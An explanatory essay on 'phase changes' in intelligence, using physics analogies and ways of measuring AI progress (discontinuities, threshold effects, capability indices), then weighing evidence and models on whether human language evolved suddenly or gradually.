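# Phase changes in intelligence and whether they are likely in future digital minds

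## What is a phase change in intelligence?

Humans differ only modestly from other great apes in their biology, but enormously in what they can do. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ in 1.23 per cent of single letters, and insertions and deletions account for about another 3 per cent, according to the review *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*. Lancaster (2024) points out in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* that the human brain has the organisation and density of neurons of a typical primate brain. Its cortex, the folded outer layer, has roughly twice as many neurons as the cortex of other great apes, but researchers have yet to confirm a type of neuron that only humans possess. Yet no other species has a language in which one sentence can sit inside another, or has sent machines to the outer solar system.

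A phase change in intelligence is a large, qualitative change in what a mind or a group of minds can do, caused by a small change in some underlying quantity, such as the number of neurons or the accuracy with which children copy their elders. One may have occurred during the evolution from ape to human, but specialists disagree about whether the evidence from fossils, genes and archaeology supports this.

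The same question arises for digital minds, meaning any intelligent systems that run on computers, whether or not they are conscious. Some authors, such as Caviola and Saad (2025) in *Futures with Digital Minds*, reserve the term for computer systems capable of subjective experience. The wider sense better suits a question about abilities, since a system can gain an ability without having subjective experience.

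### Phase transitions in physics

The term "phase change" comes from the physics of matter. As water cools from 20 °C towards 0 °C, its density changes by only a fraction of a per cent. When it freezes at 0 °C, its density drops by about 8 per cent, which is why ice floats. Temperature here is the control parameter, the quantity varied from outside, and density is the measured property. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) gives the standard account, which calls a transition "first order" when a basic property such as density jumps, and "continuous" when the change is gentler. Iron undergoes a continuous transition. Above about 770 °C it has no magnetisation of its own, and as it cools below that temperature its magnetisation grows from zero without a jump. The iron has still acquired a kind of behaviour it lacked before, so a change can be qualitative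 without being abrupt.

Strictly speaking, no finite object undergoes a phase transition. Kadanoff shows this with the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each of many "spins" points either up or down. The magnet's properties follow from a sum over all possible arrangements of the spins, and each term varies smoothly with temperature and magnetic field. A finite sum of smooth positive terms is also smooth, so a true break requires an infinite sum.

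A simple calculation with magnetic spins shows why freezing still looks abrupt. For a single spin in a field of strength *h*, in suitable units, the average magnetisation is tanh *h*, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. If *N* spins are locked together so that they always point the same way, the average becomes tanh(*Nh*). To move the average from −0.76 to +0.76, the field must go from −1 to +1 for a single spin, but only from −0.001 to +0.001 for a thousand locked spins. Both curves are smooth, but the second is a thousand times steeper, and a glass of water contains some 10²⁵ molecules. Natural transitions therefore look very sharp but are slightly rounded, as Kadanoff writes in a later paper, *Theories of Matter* (2010).

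Brains and computers have finitely many parts, so the useful questions about a change in a mind are how large it was and how narrow a range of the underlying quantity it occurred over. Asking whether the change was discontinuous in the mathematical sense is not informative.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) compares phase transitions in physics with reports of sudden gains in AI systems as developers make them larger. The analogy is limited because temperature is one number, while the "scale" of an AI system combines its training text and its internal settings, both enormously complicated. It is also unclear whether abilities come in distinct phases, as ice and water do. Krakauer and colleagues would accept that a system had entered a new phase only if they saw a reorganisation inside it, not just a sharp rise in test scores. For most abilities,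 nobody has yet done the work to meet this demanding standard. But anyone who claims a phase change should at least be able to name the quantity that changed a little and the ability that changed a lot.

### Jumps and slope changes

In discussions of AI, "sudden" can mean at least four things: a jump, a change in slope, a threshold effect or self-sustaining feedback. These have different causes and require different evidence.

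A jump is a one-off rise in some measure well above its past trend. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most mental work), the research group AI Impacts calls a jump a discontinuity when a particular advance causes it. The group measures its size by how many years the same rise would have taken at the old rate of progress. Computer chess, for example, had a discontinuity in 2007 equal to a little over five years of progress at the old rate.

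AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example of the calculation. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention has now raised it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred years "large". It adds the label "robust" where a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the departure to be meaningful, since almost any new point will miss a trend line based on sparse or noisy data.

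AI Impacts excludes measures that start from zero. For example, the number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which this method would count as infinitely many years of progress. The exclusion matters for minds because, if language was new, the amount of language also started from zero, and there is no past rate to divide by. AI Impacts replies that an important novelty should also show up in some broader measure that does have a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This rule is reasonable for commercial technology but harder to apply to apes two million years ago, because nobody recorded such measures over time.

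A discontinuity is a departure from a measure's past trend, whereas speed is how much the measure changes per year. A quantity that doubles every six months for ten years grows about a millionfold without a discontinuity, because each doubling continues the trend. If a quantity has been rising by one unit a decade and then gains two units overnight, it has jumped ahead by twenty years of progress at the earlier rate, but the gain may still be too small to matter.

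This confusion has hampered the debate about AI "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman systems. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles in four years before it ever doubles in one, a definition that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adopts in its survey of the field. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown. So "slow" in this debate means continuous, and a slow takeoff could still cause upheaval. An early takeoff need not be a sudden one either. The same survey notes that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario with very short timelines, may be consistent with gradual takeoff.

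A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with no sudden rise when it begins. It is easy to mistake for a jump. Suppose an index of AI ability has been rising by 10 points a year. In a jump, a new model scores 15 points above the trend, and progress then continues at 10 points a year. In a slope change, no new model stands out from the trend, but the rate doubles to 20 points a year.

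| Months since the change | Old trend | Jump of 15 points | Rate doubles to 20 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| 18 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| 36 | 30 | 45 | 60 |

After 18 months both worlds stand at 30, which is 15 points above the old trend, so a single reading taken then can't show whether there was a jump or the rate doubled. AI Impacts' formula would give a discontinuity of one and a half years in either case. Readings at six months would distinguish the two worlds, and so would waiting until the third year, when the gap above the old trend is still 15 points after the jump but has reached 30 where the rate doubled. AI Impacts' researchers keep the old trend after one surprising point, but if there are two in a row, they usually conclude that a faster mode of growth has begun.

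A jump of one and a half years is well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires. It would still matter a good deal in a field that produces several new generations of systems a year, so it makes sense to report the number of years as well as whether it passes a cut-off.

### Threshold effects and feedback

In a threshold effect, results change suddenly while the ability behind them grows smoothly. For example, a task might have ten steps, where a mistake at any step makes the whole task fail. A worker, human or digital, who gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will complete the task 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, the success rate is 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 90 per cent. Someone who counts only completed tasks will see a worker who usually fails become dependable, although reliability at each step rose by less than a quarter.

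Some of these effects are illusions of measurement, and would look gradual if the scoring gave credit for each correct step. But work is often useful only once it is finished, just as a bridge that is nine-tenths built carries no traffic. In such cases the change in usefulness is real and abrupt, but it would be a mistake to infer that the underlying ability also jumped.

Self-sustaining feedback, in which progress speeds up further progress, is a different kind of change. The usual example is AI that does AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines a software intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress while computing power and human labour stay fixed. Such a process sustains itself only above a critical value, below which each improvement leads to a smaller one and the process dies out. AI Impacts notes that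 this is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though it could come to look much like one from the outside.

Only the feedback case has a phase change built into it, since a slight shift across the critical value determines whether the process dies out or keeps going. A chart may show nothing unusual on the day of the crossing. A jump can also occur without a phase change, for instance when a company spends a hundred times more than its rivals and gets a proportionally better system, because the cause is then as large as the effect. And if the underlying quantity crosses the sensitive range so slowly that the effect spreads over centuries, a phase change may produce no visible jump.

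### Terms for measuring AI progress

Most of the evidence on digital minds concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units, that learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. Its parameters are the network's adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, and training changes them little by little to improve the predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

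Training loss measures a model's remaining error in predicting the next word. If the model assigned probability *p* to the word that came next, its loss on that word is −ln *p*, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training loss is the average of these losses over many words. It tends to fall smoothly, which makes it a useful contrast with the scores people care about.

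Those scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking them. *Interpreting ECI*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the leading systems score close to the maximum. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that the leading systems went from about 5 per cent to about 25 per cent during 2025 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in many fields.

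Language models are no longer trained only by prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and receives a score, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Transformer reports that all major general-purpose models now undergo reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through this training, to work through a problem at length before it answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes particularly large gains in mathematics, software and science to letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps. Developers can thus increase at least two quantities, the compute used in training and the compute used for each answer, which supports the complaint by Krakauer and colleagues that "scale" is not a simple measure like temperature.

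Because single benchmarks saturate, researchers combine many of them into a capability index, one score for a model's general ability. Epoch AI builds its index, the ECI, from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and the expected score is

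1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

This is an S-curve, and it has a built-in threshold effect. To climb from 10 to 90 per cent on a benchmark, a model needs to gain about 4.4/*a* points of capability. Suppose again that the index rises by a steady 10 points a year. The climb then takes under eleven months on a benchmark with a steepness of 0.5 and more than four years on one with a steepness of 0.1, even though capability rises at the same steady rate in both cases.

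The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150, as a staff member explains in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A time horizon is easier to picture. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate. The best-known series comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and covers a narrower range of work than the index, mostly coding. A horizon has to be reported with its success rate, because the same system will have a longer horizon at 50 per cent than at 80. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December the strongest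 systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but "often" is a looser standard than "reliably", so the two figures do not form a single trend.

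## Did human language and thought appear suddenly?

The best-known argument for a sudden origin is about grammar. In *Why Only Us* (2016), the computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky argue that a single mutation gave one human ancestor the core of language, and that this core could not have existed in partial form. If they are right, a small change to one gene caused an extremely sharp phase change in the human lineage. Their critics think language took many mutations and far more time.

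### The case for a single mutation

Berwick and Chomsky call the core operation Merge. It takes two items and forms a set from them, so "the" and "book" become {the, book}. Merge can also apply to its own output, building {bought, {the, book}} and so on, with no limit on the number of layers. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014), in *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, also use Merge to explain how a word can be pronounced in one position but understood in another. In "guess what boys eat", speakers pronounce "what" before "boys" but understand it as the thing eaten. Merge first builds {boys, {eat, what}}, then combines that set with the "what" inside it to form {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. This puts "what" in both positions, and speakers normally pronounce only the first.

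If this one operation and a stock of words yield most of grammar, language required only a small evolutionary change. Bolhuis and colleagues, who include Berwick and Chomsky, argue that almost everything else was already in place, such as hearing fine enough to tell "b" from "p". They date the change by the oldest undisputed symbolic objects, which are pierced shell beads from African sites about 100,000 years old and engraved plaques from Blombos Cave in South Africa about 80,000 years old. Anatomically modern humans had existed for about 100,000 years by then. The language faculty is also uniform across humans today, which suggests to Bolhuis and colleagues that it is young and has not evolved since it appeared. For example, a child from England who grew up in northern Alaska would readily learn Eskimo-Aleut.

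*Wandering tales*, an article on the origins of language, quotes a passage in which Chomsky gives the name Prometheus to the first person with Merge. Prometheus had nobody to talk to, which would be a problem if language evolved for communication. Chomsky answers that Merge was first of all a new way of thinking, so it benefited Prometheus at once, and that speech came later.

### Could there be half a grammar?

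Pinker and Bloom (1990), in *Natural language and natural selection*, had already answered an earlier form of this argument. They argue that language, like the eye, is too intricate to have been produced by anything but natural selection. They accept that a single rule of grammar may be all-or-nothing, but a parent with *n* rules could have a child with *n* + 1, so grammar could still have grown one rule at a time. Pidgins, telegrams, headlines and the speech of small children show that reduced grammars are useful. A mutant's relatives might share the new rule, and other listeners could work out much of the meaning without it, as anyone can with "skid crash hospital". Even a little grammar is useful, for example in telling a traveller whether the right trail passes in front of a big tree or behind it.

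Selection can even build a trait that is useless until it is complete, if the animal can learn. Pinker and Bloom describe a 1987 simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan of a neural network with 20 connections, each with two possible settings. The network gives no benefit unless all 20 settings are correct. Mutation alone would produce the correct combination in about one in a million (2²⁰) organisms. Hinton and Nowlan then let genes fix about ten of the connections and left the organism to try out settings for the rest. About one organism in a thousand (2¹⁰) is born with its ten fixed connections correct, and it has a good chance of finding the other settings within a thousand trials. Its descendants succeed sooner if they inherit more of the correct settings, so selection favors each additional correct setting before the full set is inherited.

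If grammar comes down to a single rule, called Merge, it can't have evolved by adding rules one by one. Berwick and Chomsky wrote in *Why Only Us* that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, say it is a fallacy to infer from this that Merge came from a single mutation, and they call it the "no half-Merge" fallacy. They rely on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry it out. Merge may be indivisible as a computation even if the brain circuits behind it needed many genetic changes. Similarly, biologists don't conclude that counting or walking upright came from one mutation, even though nobody can half-count or be half-bipedal.

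Martins and Boeckx also sketch how Merge might have evolved in two steps. The first would combine separate items ("external" Merge), and the second would combine a structure with a part of itself ("internal" Merge), as in the example of what boys eat. They argue that the second step produces crossing dependencies, which take more memory to track.

In *All or nothing*, Berwick and Chomsky (2019) reject the two steps. On textbook analyses, even "where are you going" needs internal Merge, although its dependencies do not cross. Each proposed step is also more complex than plain Merge because it adds a condition on which items may combine. These are reasonable objections to that particular sequence. But Berwick and Chomsky also agree that an operation's formal simplicity doesn't determine how many evolutionary steps produced it, and that many steps came before Merge. They say they never held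 otherwise. The case for a single mutation therefore has to rest on evidence from biology.

### The odds of a single large mutation

*Why Only Us* argues that there was too little time for several mutations to arise and spread. de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) tested this argument in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* by accepting Berwick and Chomsky's premises and calculating the odds. Boeckx is also an author of this paper, so it is not independent of the earlier critique.

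The premises are a window of about 100,000 years, a breeding population of at most 15,000 and a mutation that works in a single copy and helps its owner whether or not anyone else has it. The advantage is *s*, where *s* = 0.1 means 10 per cent more offspring. A new mutation usually disappears by bad luck while it is still rare. For populations of this size, the chance that it instead spreads to everyone is close to

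1 − e^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*)).

We also need the chance that a mutation with a given advantage arises at all. Theory predicts that the advantages of beneficial mutations follow an exponential distribution, in which large ones are very rare. De Boer and colleagues set the average using measurements from a virus, because nobody has such data for humans. The measurements suggested an average advantage between 1/53 and 1/37, but the team chose 1/30 to avoid a bias against large mutations. The share of beneficial mutations with an advantage of at least *s* is then e^(−30*s*). The two formulas give the following values.

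| Advantage *s* | Share of beneficial mutations at least this large | Chance that one copy spreads to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3 million | 33% |
| 1 | 1 in 11 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring is about fifty times more likely to spread than one that adds 1 per cent, but such large mutations are so rare that this hardly matters. De Boer and colleagues then simulated successive mutations until their combined advantage reached 1, which no single mutation achieved alone. With these settings, the average successful mutation adds about 0.065, so a run takes around fifteen of them, and almost every run included at least one between 0.1 and 0.4. The most likely history is therefore a moderate number of medium-sized steps.

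The argument from lack of time fails, because language had enough time to evolve either suddenly or gradually. Pinker and Bloom cite a classic calculation by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane that a variant with a 1 per cent advantage goes from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent of a population in a little over 4,000 generations. That is 100,000 years or slightly more, which is roughly all the time available. But larger advantages spread faster, and many mutations can spread at once.

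The argument from improbability is less secure, because mutations may affect humans differently from viruses. But the average advantage of a beneficial mutation would have to be about 0.22, more than six times the value de Boer and colleagues used, for even one in a hundred to double the number of offspring. Their result depends more on the assumption that Merge brought an enormous advantage. If it gave its first owner only 10 per cent more offspring, mutations of that size are common enough, and one could have spread through the population in several hundred generations. The calculation makes a single mutation that greatly increased fitness very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one that completed Merge and at first helped only a little.

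### The search for a language gene

The gene FOXP2 once seemed to fit a single-mutation theory. Some people with one damaged copy have trouble with language but otherwise normal intelligence. The human version of its protein differs from that of other primates in two places. In 2002, Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported signs that natural selection had spread these changes within the last 200,000 years.

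Their evidence was a statistic called Tajima's D, which becomes strongly negative when a stretch of DNA has unusually many rare variants. This happens after a favoured mutation spreads through a population along with its neighbouring DNA, because the older variants disappear and the new ones are still rare. But Enard's team had tested only three segments of the gene, in only 20 people. Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues repeated the test on the whole gene in 53 genomes from around the world (*No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, 2018). In the pooled sample D was −1.31, among the lowest 5 per cent of comparable stretches of the genome. When they separated Africans from people whose ancestors had left Africa, the values were about −0.57 and −0.66, and neither was unusual. A second, larger collection of genomes gave the same pattern. The apparent selection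 had come from mixing a few Africans into a mostly Eurasian sample.

Neanderthals and Denisovans, two extinct human groups whose ancestors split from ours about 600,000 years ago, also carried both changes. Selection might have favoured the changes before that split, but Atkinson and colleagues' test for ancient selection was inconclusive.

This leaves Berwick and Chomsky's theory without a candidate gene, but it does not refute them, since they had already denied, with Bolhuis, that FOXP2 was "the" gene for language. De Boer and colleagues note that very few mutations are found in all modern humans but not in their extinct relatives, and that none of these is specifically linked to language. Martins and Boeckx know of no new behaviour in any species that came from a single mutation. A fault in one gene can disable a faculty that depends on many genes, so the damage done by FOXP2 mutations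 is compatible with a gradual origin of language. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* raises the possibility that several human-specific changes, each with a fairly subtle effect, together produced the language faculty.

### Beads, ochre and the "human revolution"

Archaeologists long held that the elements of modern behaviour appeared together in Europe around 50,000 years ago. *Expanding the causal menu*, a philosophical article on human evolution, recalls that this was described as an "explosion" or "revolution". Some archaeologists proposed that a late genetic change had produced language at about that time. But *What is human language, when did it evolve* points out that people had already left Africa for other parts of the world by around 70,000 years ago. A mutation in Europe would have had to spread to all of them afterwards.

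The anthropologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued against the idea of a package in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They showed that many of its supposed elements, such as blades, bone tools, pigments and long-distance trade, appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at sites far apart in place and time. Later finds have pushed some elements back much further. In *Radical Revision To Timeline Of Human Behavior Evolution*, Tarlach describes worked ochre and small, precise tools from Olorgesailie, Kenya, that are more than 300,000 years old.

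Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, re-examined the African record and found neither a threshold at which a complete package of modern behaviors appeared nor a smooth rise across the continent. Innovations appeared in some regions but not others, and some later vanished. They conclude that the pattern reflects differences in how large and connected populations were more than a change in the brain.

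Defenders of a late change can still point to a difference in the pace of innovation. *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* describes a record in which each early innovation was followed by hundreds of thousands of years of stasis, sometimes more than a million, until about 100,000 years ago, when innovations such as pigments, beads, engravings and fire-hardened materials began to build on one another. If that reading is right, the archaeological record shows innovation speeding up, whatever the cause, but no sudden jump. But wood, hides and body paint rarely survive, so people in the earlier period may have made more than the record shows.

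### When did everyone have language?

Genetic data can limit how recently the capacity for language appeared, without relying on beads. All living peoples have language, and their languages have similar structures. The capacity was therefore probably present before the first lasting split among the ancestors of people alive today, because otherwise some population would now lack it. *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years* (Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues, 2025) dates that split, between the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa and those of everyone else, to about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. The estimate draws on 15 genetic studies, whose ranges run from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago.

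This is the latest date by which the capacity must have existed, and it could be much older. The argument also assumes that a useful mutation could not have crossed between the two branches after they split, though a small amount of interbreeding would have been enough to carry one across. If the date holds, it rules out versions of the single-mutation story in which Merge appears within the last 100,000 years. The palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall co-wrote both this paper and the 2014 essay by Bolhuis and colleagues. In this paper, he and his co-authors place the capacity some 35,000 years before symbolic objects became routine. They suggest that language triggered that behaviour, which would mean the trigger took a long time to have its effect.

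Others date language much earlier. *On the antiquity of language* (Dediu and Levinson, 2013) argues that Neanderthals had something like modern speech and language, which would make language about half a million years old. *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago* (Lieberman, 2015), a reply to Bolhuis and colleagues, argues that language evolved over millions of years.

### The gap between humans and other animals

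In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue that the gap between the minds of humans and other living animals is deep and extends well beyond language. In their view, other animals respond to similarities they can perceive, but only humans grasp that two situations that look nothing alike can share a structure. For example, a person can see that a password does for an account what a key does for a lock.

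Several animals combine calls. *Compositionality in animals and humans* describes male Campbell's monkeys, which give a "krak" alarm for leopards and add "-oo" to make a call for a wide range of disturbances. African birds called pied babblers join an alert call to a recruitment call when they want help against a predator on the ground. But these may not be real combinations. *Compositionality in human and animal communication* explains how a similar case in Japanese great tits could also be two separate calls, one warning of danger and one calling other birds over, with listeners inferring what the two mean together.

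A 2025 study in *Science* by Mélissa Berthet and colleagues seemed to narrow the gap further. They recorded 735 calls from 30 wild bonobos and noted up to 336 features of the circumstances of each call. They placed the calls on a statistical map, with calls made in similar circumstances close together, and measured whether the position of a pair of calls differed from the one expected from its two parts. They concluded that in some pairs one call modifies the meaning of the other, much as words do.

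Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026), in *Structure without semantics*, fed the same procedure 10,000 sets of random data in which calls had no meaning. It should have found something in about 5 per cent of them, but it found something in 34.5 per cent, and in 84.3 per cent when the random data had the same gaps as the real records. The researchers then shuffled the call labels in the real data and rebuilt the map each time. About 26 per cent of the shuffled versions separated the calls at least as well as the true labels did.

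So the bonobo result doesn't stand as published, but that isn't evidence that bonobos lack the ability. The shuffling test covers all 26 call types at once, so it could miss real differences among a few of them. Some of the pairs had as few as five recordings. Even if Berthet and colleagues' interpretation is right, bonobos combine calls in pairs, and no one has shown an animal treating a pair as a unit and combining it again, as Merge does.

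We can't tell how quickly human language and thought evolved from the size of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The two lineages separated more than six million years ago, and all the intermediate species, such as *Homo erectus*, are extinct. Even gradual change would look sudden if we compared only the surviving species.

### Neuron counts

A sudden change in thought might have left a mark on the brain's basic structure. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel looked for one by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples. She estimated that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with about 16 billion in the cortex, which is close to what one would expect for a primate brain of that size. Humans' advantage over other apes comes from having a large primate brain, since primate brains pack neurons far more densely than rodent brains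 do.

The neuron counts are evidence against a break in how evolution built brains. But they do not show how the neurons connect, and the small rewiring that Berwick and Chomsky propose would not change them. Brain size is also not enough to explain language. Pinker and Bloom point to people with abnormally small brains who still acquire it.

### Sudden by which clock?

Much of the disagreement comes from describing the same events on different timescales. Berwick and Chomsky make a claim about generations, and 100,000 years contains between 3,000 and 4,000 of them. The genetic evidence gives no positive support to the idea that all of language arose in a single generation, and the calculation by de Boer and colleagues makes it very unlikely if the benefit was as large as the theory supposes. A narrower claim remains possible, that the ability to build sentences without limit appeared quickly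 once many earlier changes were in place.

The evidence contradicts the idea of a "human revolution" 50,000 years ago. The components of modern behaviour appeared piecemeal over at least 300,000 years, and language probably existed by about 135,000 years ago and may be several times older. There is better evidence that innovations accumulated faster after about 100,000 years ago, although patchy preservation may exaggerate the increase.

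The change was abrupt on almost any of these accounts when compared with the more than 3.5 billion years of life's history. Even two million years is less than a thousandth of that. In that time, one lineage of apes gained language and a growing stock of shared knowledge, while its brain still followed the usual primate plan.

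## How can a small change in brains or groups have a large effect?

If the human brain is largely an enlarged primate brain, some modest change in brains or groups must have had a very large effect. Four proposed mechanisms are specific enough to follow step by step: an advantage from combining signals, the accumulation of culture, a larger capacity for information, and what the physicist David Deutsch calls universality. More than one may have contributed.

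### From calls to words

In *Survival of the clearest*, Pinker (2000) imagines organisms that use a different vowel for every concept. Each new vowel lets them talk about one more thing, but it also makes the vowels harder to tell apart, so listeners make more mistakes. In 1999 the theoretical biologists Martin Nowak and David Krakauer showed that such mistakes limit the benefit of adding more signals, and they called this the error limit.

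Plotkin and Nowak (2001), in *Major Transitions in Language Evolution*, calculate how much a language can convey when listeners can confuse its sounds. They place the sounds along a line of length 1 and set the similarity of two sounds a distance *d* apart to e^(−*αd*), where a larger *α* means sharper hearing. The chance that a listener identifies a sound correctly is 1 divided by the sum of that sound's similarities to every sound in the set, including itself. The sum of these chances over all the sounds is the average number of things that speakers can get across, which serves as the language's payoff. The payoff cannot exceed 1 + *α*/2, however many sounds there are.

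With *α* = 10, the payoff cannot exceed 6, however many sounds are used. Two sounds at opposite ends of the line give a payoff of almost exactly 2, six evenly spaced sounds give 4.8, and eleven give 5.6. If some messages matter more than others, extra sounds can even lower the payoff, because adding a call for something trivial makes the call for "leopard" easier to mishear. Natural selection then favours a small set of calls, such as the handful that vervet monkeys use.

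Combining sounds into words removes the limit. Six sounds that nobody confuses would make 36 words of two sounds each, and 7,776 words of five. Real listeners do confuse sounds, but a language can leave most possible strings unused, so one misheard sound rarely turns a word into another. Plotkin and Nowak apply Claude Shannon's 1948 theorem from information theory to show that the number of words listeners can tell apart can grow exponentially with word length, while the error rate falls towards zero.

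The mathematics is sound, but the error limit may not have held real animals back. *Orangutan information broadcast via consonant-like and vowel-like calls breaches mathematical models* reports that orangutan calls do not fit the models' predictions, and points out that researchers had almost ignored what happens to a call on its way to the listener. Animals may also have started combining sounds well before they ran out of distinct ones. *Bat vocal sequences enhance contextual information independently of syllable order* argues that they probably began with one or a few sounds, repeated them in sequences, and only later varied the sequences to convey information.

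### When grammar beats separate signals

Grammar saves memory in a similar way. With *n* nouns and *m* verbs, a learner needs only *n* + *m* words to describe *n* × *m* events, because any noun can go with any verb. Without grammar, the learner needs a separate signal for each event.

| Nouns | Verbs | Words needed with grammar | Signals needed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
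| 10 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 10,000 |

In *Language's place in nature*, Stumpf illustrates the first row with a lion and a zebra that can each run or sleep. Grammar has no advantage in this case, because four signals would work as well as two nouns and two verbs.

Nowak, Plotkin and Jansen (2000), in *The evolution of syntactic communication*, calculated how many messages a group must need before natural selection favours grammar. In their model, people are born knowing no words and learn them from others. Each person has *b* opportunities in a lifetime to learn a word, and remembers it with probability *q* each time. A word that makes up a fraction *φ* of speech then passes from each person who knows it to *R* = *bqφ* others. The word dies out if *R* is below 1, but if *R* is above 1, the share of people who know it settles at 1 − 1/*R*.

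Now suppose there are *n* nouns and *n* verbs, and that only a fraction *p* of the *n*² possible events are worth talking about.

- A separate signal for each of these events has *R* = *bq*/(*pn*²), and the share of people who lack it is *pn*²/(*bq*).
- A noun or verb has *R* = *bq*/(2*n*), because each occasion teaches either a noun or a verb. People need both words to understand a sentence, and the share who lack at least one is about 1.5/*R*, or 3*n*/(*bq*), as long as *R* is well above 1.

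Grammar does better when fewer people lack the words for an event than lack a separate signal for it, which means 3*n* < *pn*², or *np* > 3. *np* is the number of relevant events in which a typical word occurs, so a typical word must be useful in more than three messages. With ten nouns and ten verbs, separate signals do better if 20 of the 100 events matter, the two systems do equally well at 30, and grammar does better at 50. If nouns and verbs are harder to remember than whole signals, the threshold is higher.

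Well past the threshold, grammar allows far more messages than separate signals do. If *bq* is 200, a group can maintain at most 200 separate signals. It could instead maintain up to 100 nouns and 100 verbs, which make 10,000 sentences, including many that nobody has heard before. But at the threshold, grammar and separate signals are equally good, and just above it grammar is only slightly better. Grammar would therefore spread slowly at first, and its benefits would grow as people found more to talk about. Plotkin and Nowak suggest that changes in our ancestors' social lives gave them more to talk about.

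The model compares two finished systems and does not explain how listeners understood the first person to use grammar. As Pinker and Bloom argued, though, listeners can often guess what a combination means. The model also assumes that animals do not combine signals, which is now disputed. *Utterance evolution*, for example, describes chimpanzees that combine a call identifying the caller with one about food or greeting.

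### How accurately must children learn a grammar?

A grammar is useful only if other people share it. In 2001 Nowak, Natalia Komarova and Partha Niyogi modelled a population in which children choose among many candidate grammars after hearing a limited number of sentences. People who are better understood have more children, but some children learn a different grammar from their parents. The model has a "coherence threshold", a minimum accuracy of learning below which no grammar can become common.

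A simple case shows how sharp the threshold is. Suppose there are very many candidate grammars, and that a speaker of one can understand a quarter of the sentences in any other. If a share *x* of people use the leading grammar, they understand one another completely and everyone else a quarter of the time. Let *Q* be the chance that a child learns its parent's grammar correctly. Being better understood makes up for the children who switch only if *Q* is at least two thirds. In general, if speakers understand a fraction *a* of any other grammar, the threshold is

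*Q* = 2√*a* / (1 + √*a*).

At an accuracy of 66 per cent, no grammar can remain common. At 67 per cent, one grammar can hold steady at 38 per cent of the population, and at 70 per cent it can hold steady at half. There is no stable state in which the most common grammar is at, say, 10 per cent, so this is a jump in the mathematical sense, like the change in density when water freezes.

The jump may not happen as soon as learning accuracy crosses the threshold. At 70 per cent accuracy, a grammar used by fewer than a fifth of people still dies out, because its speakers seldom meet one another. A population with thoroughly mixed grammars could stay that way until one grammar passed that share by chance, much as very pure water can stay liquid below 0 °C. Komarova and Nowak (2003) found that finite populations need slightly more accurate learning than infinite ones but otherwise behave almost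 the same way.

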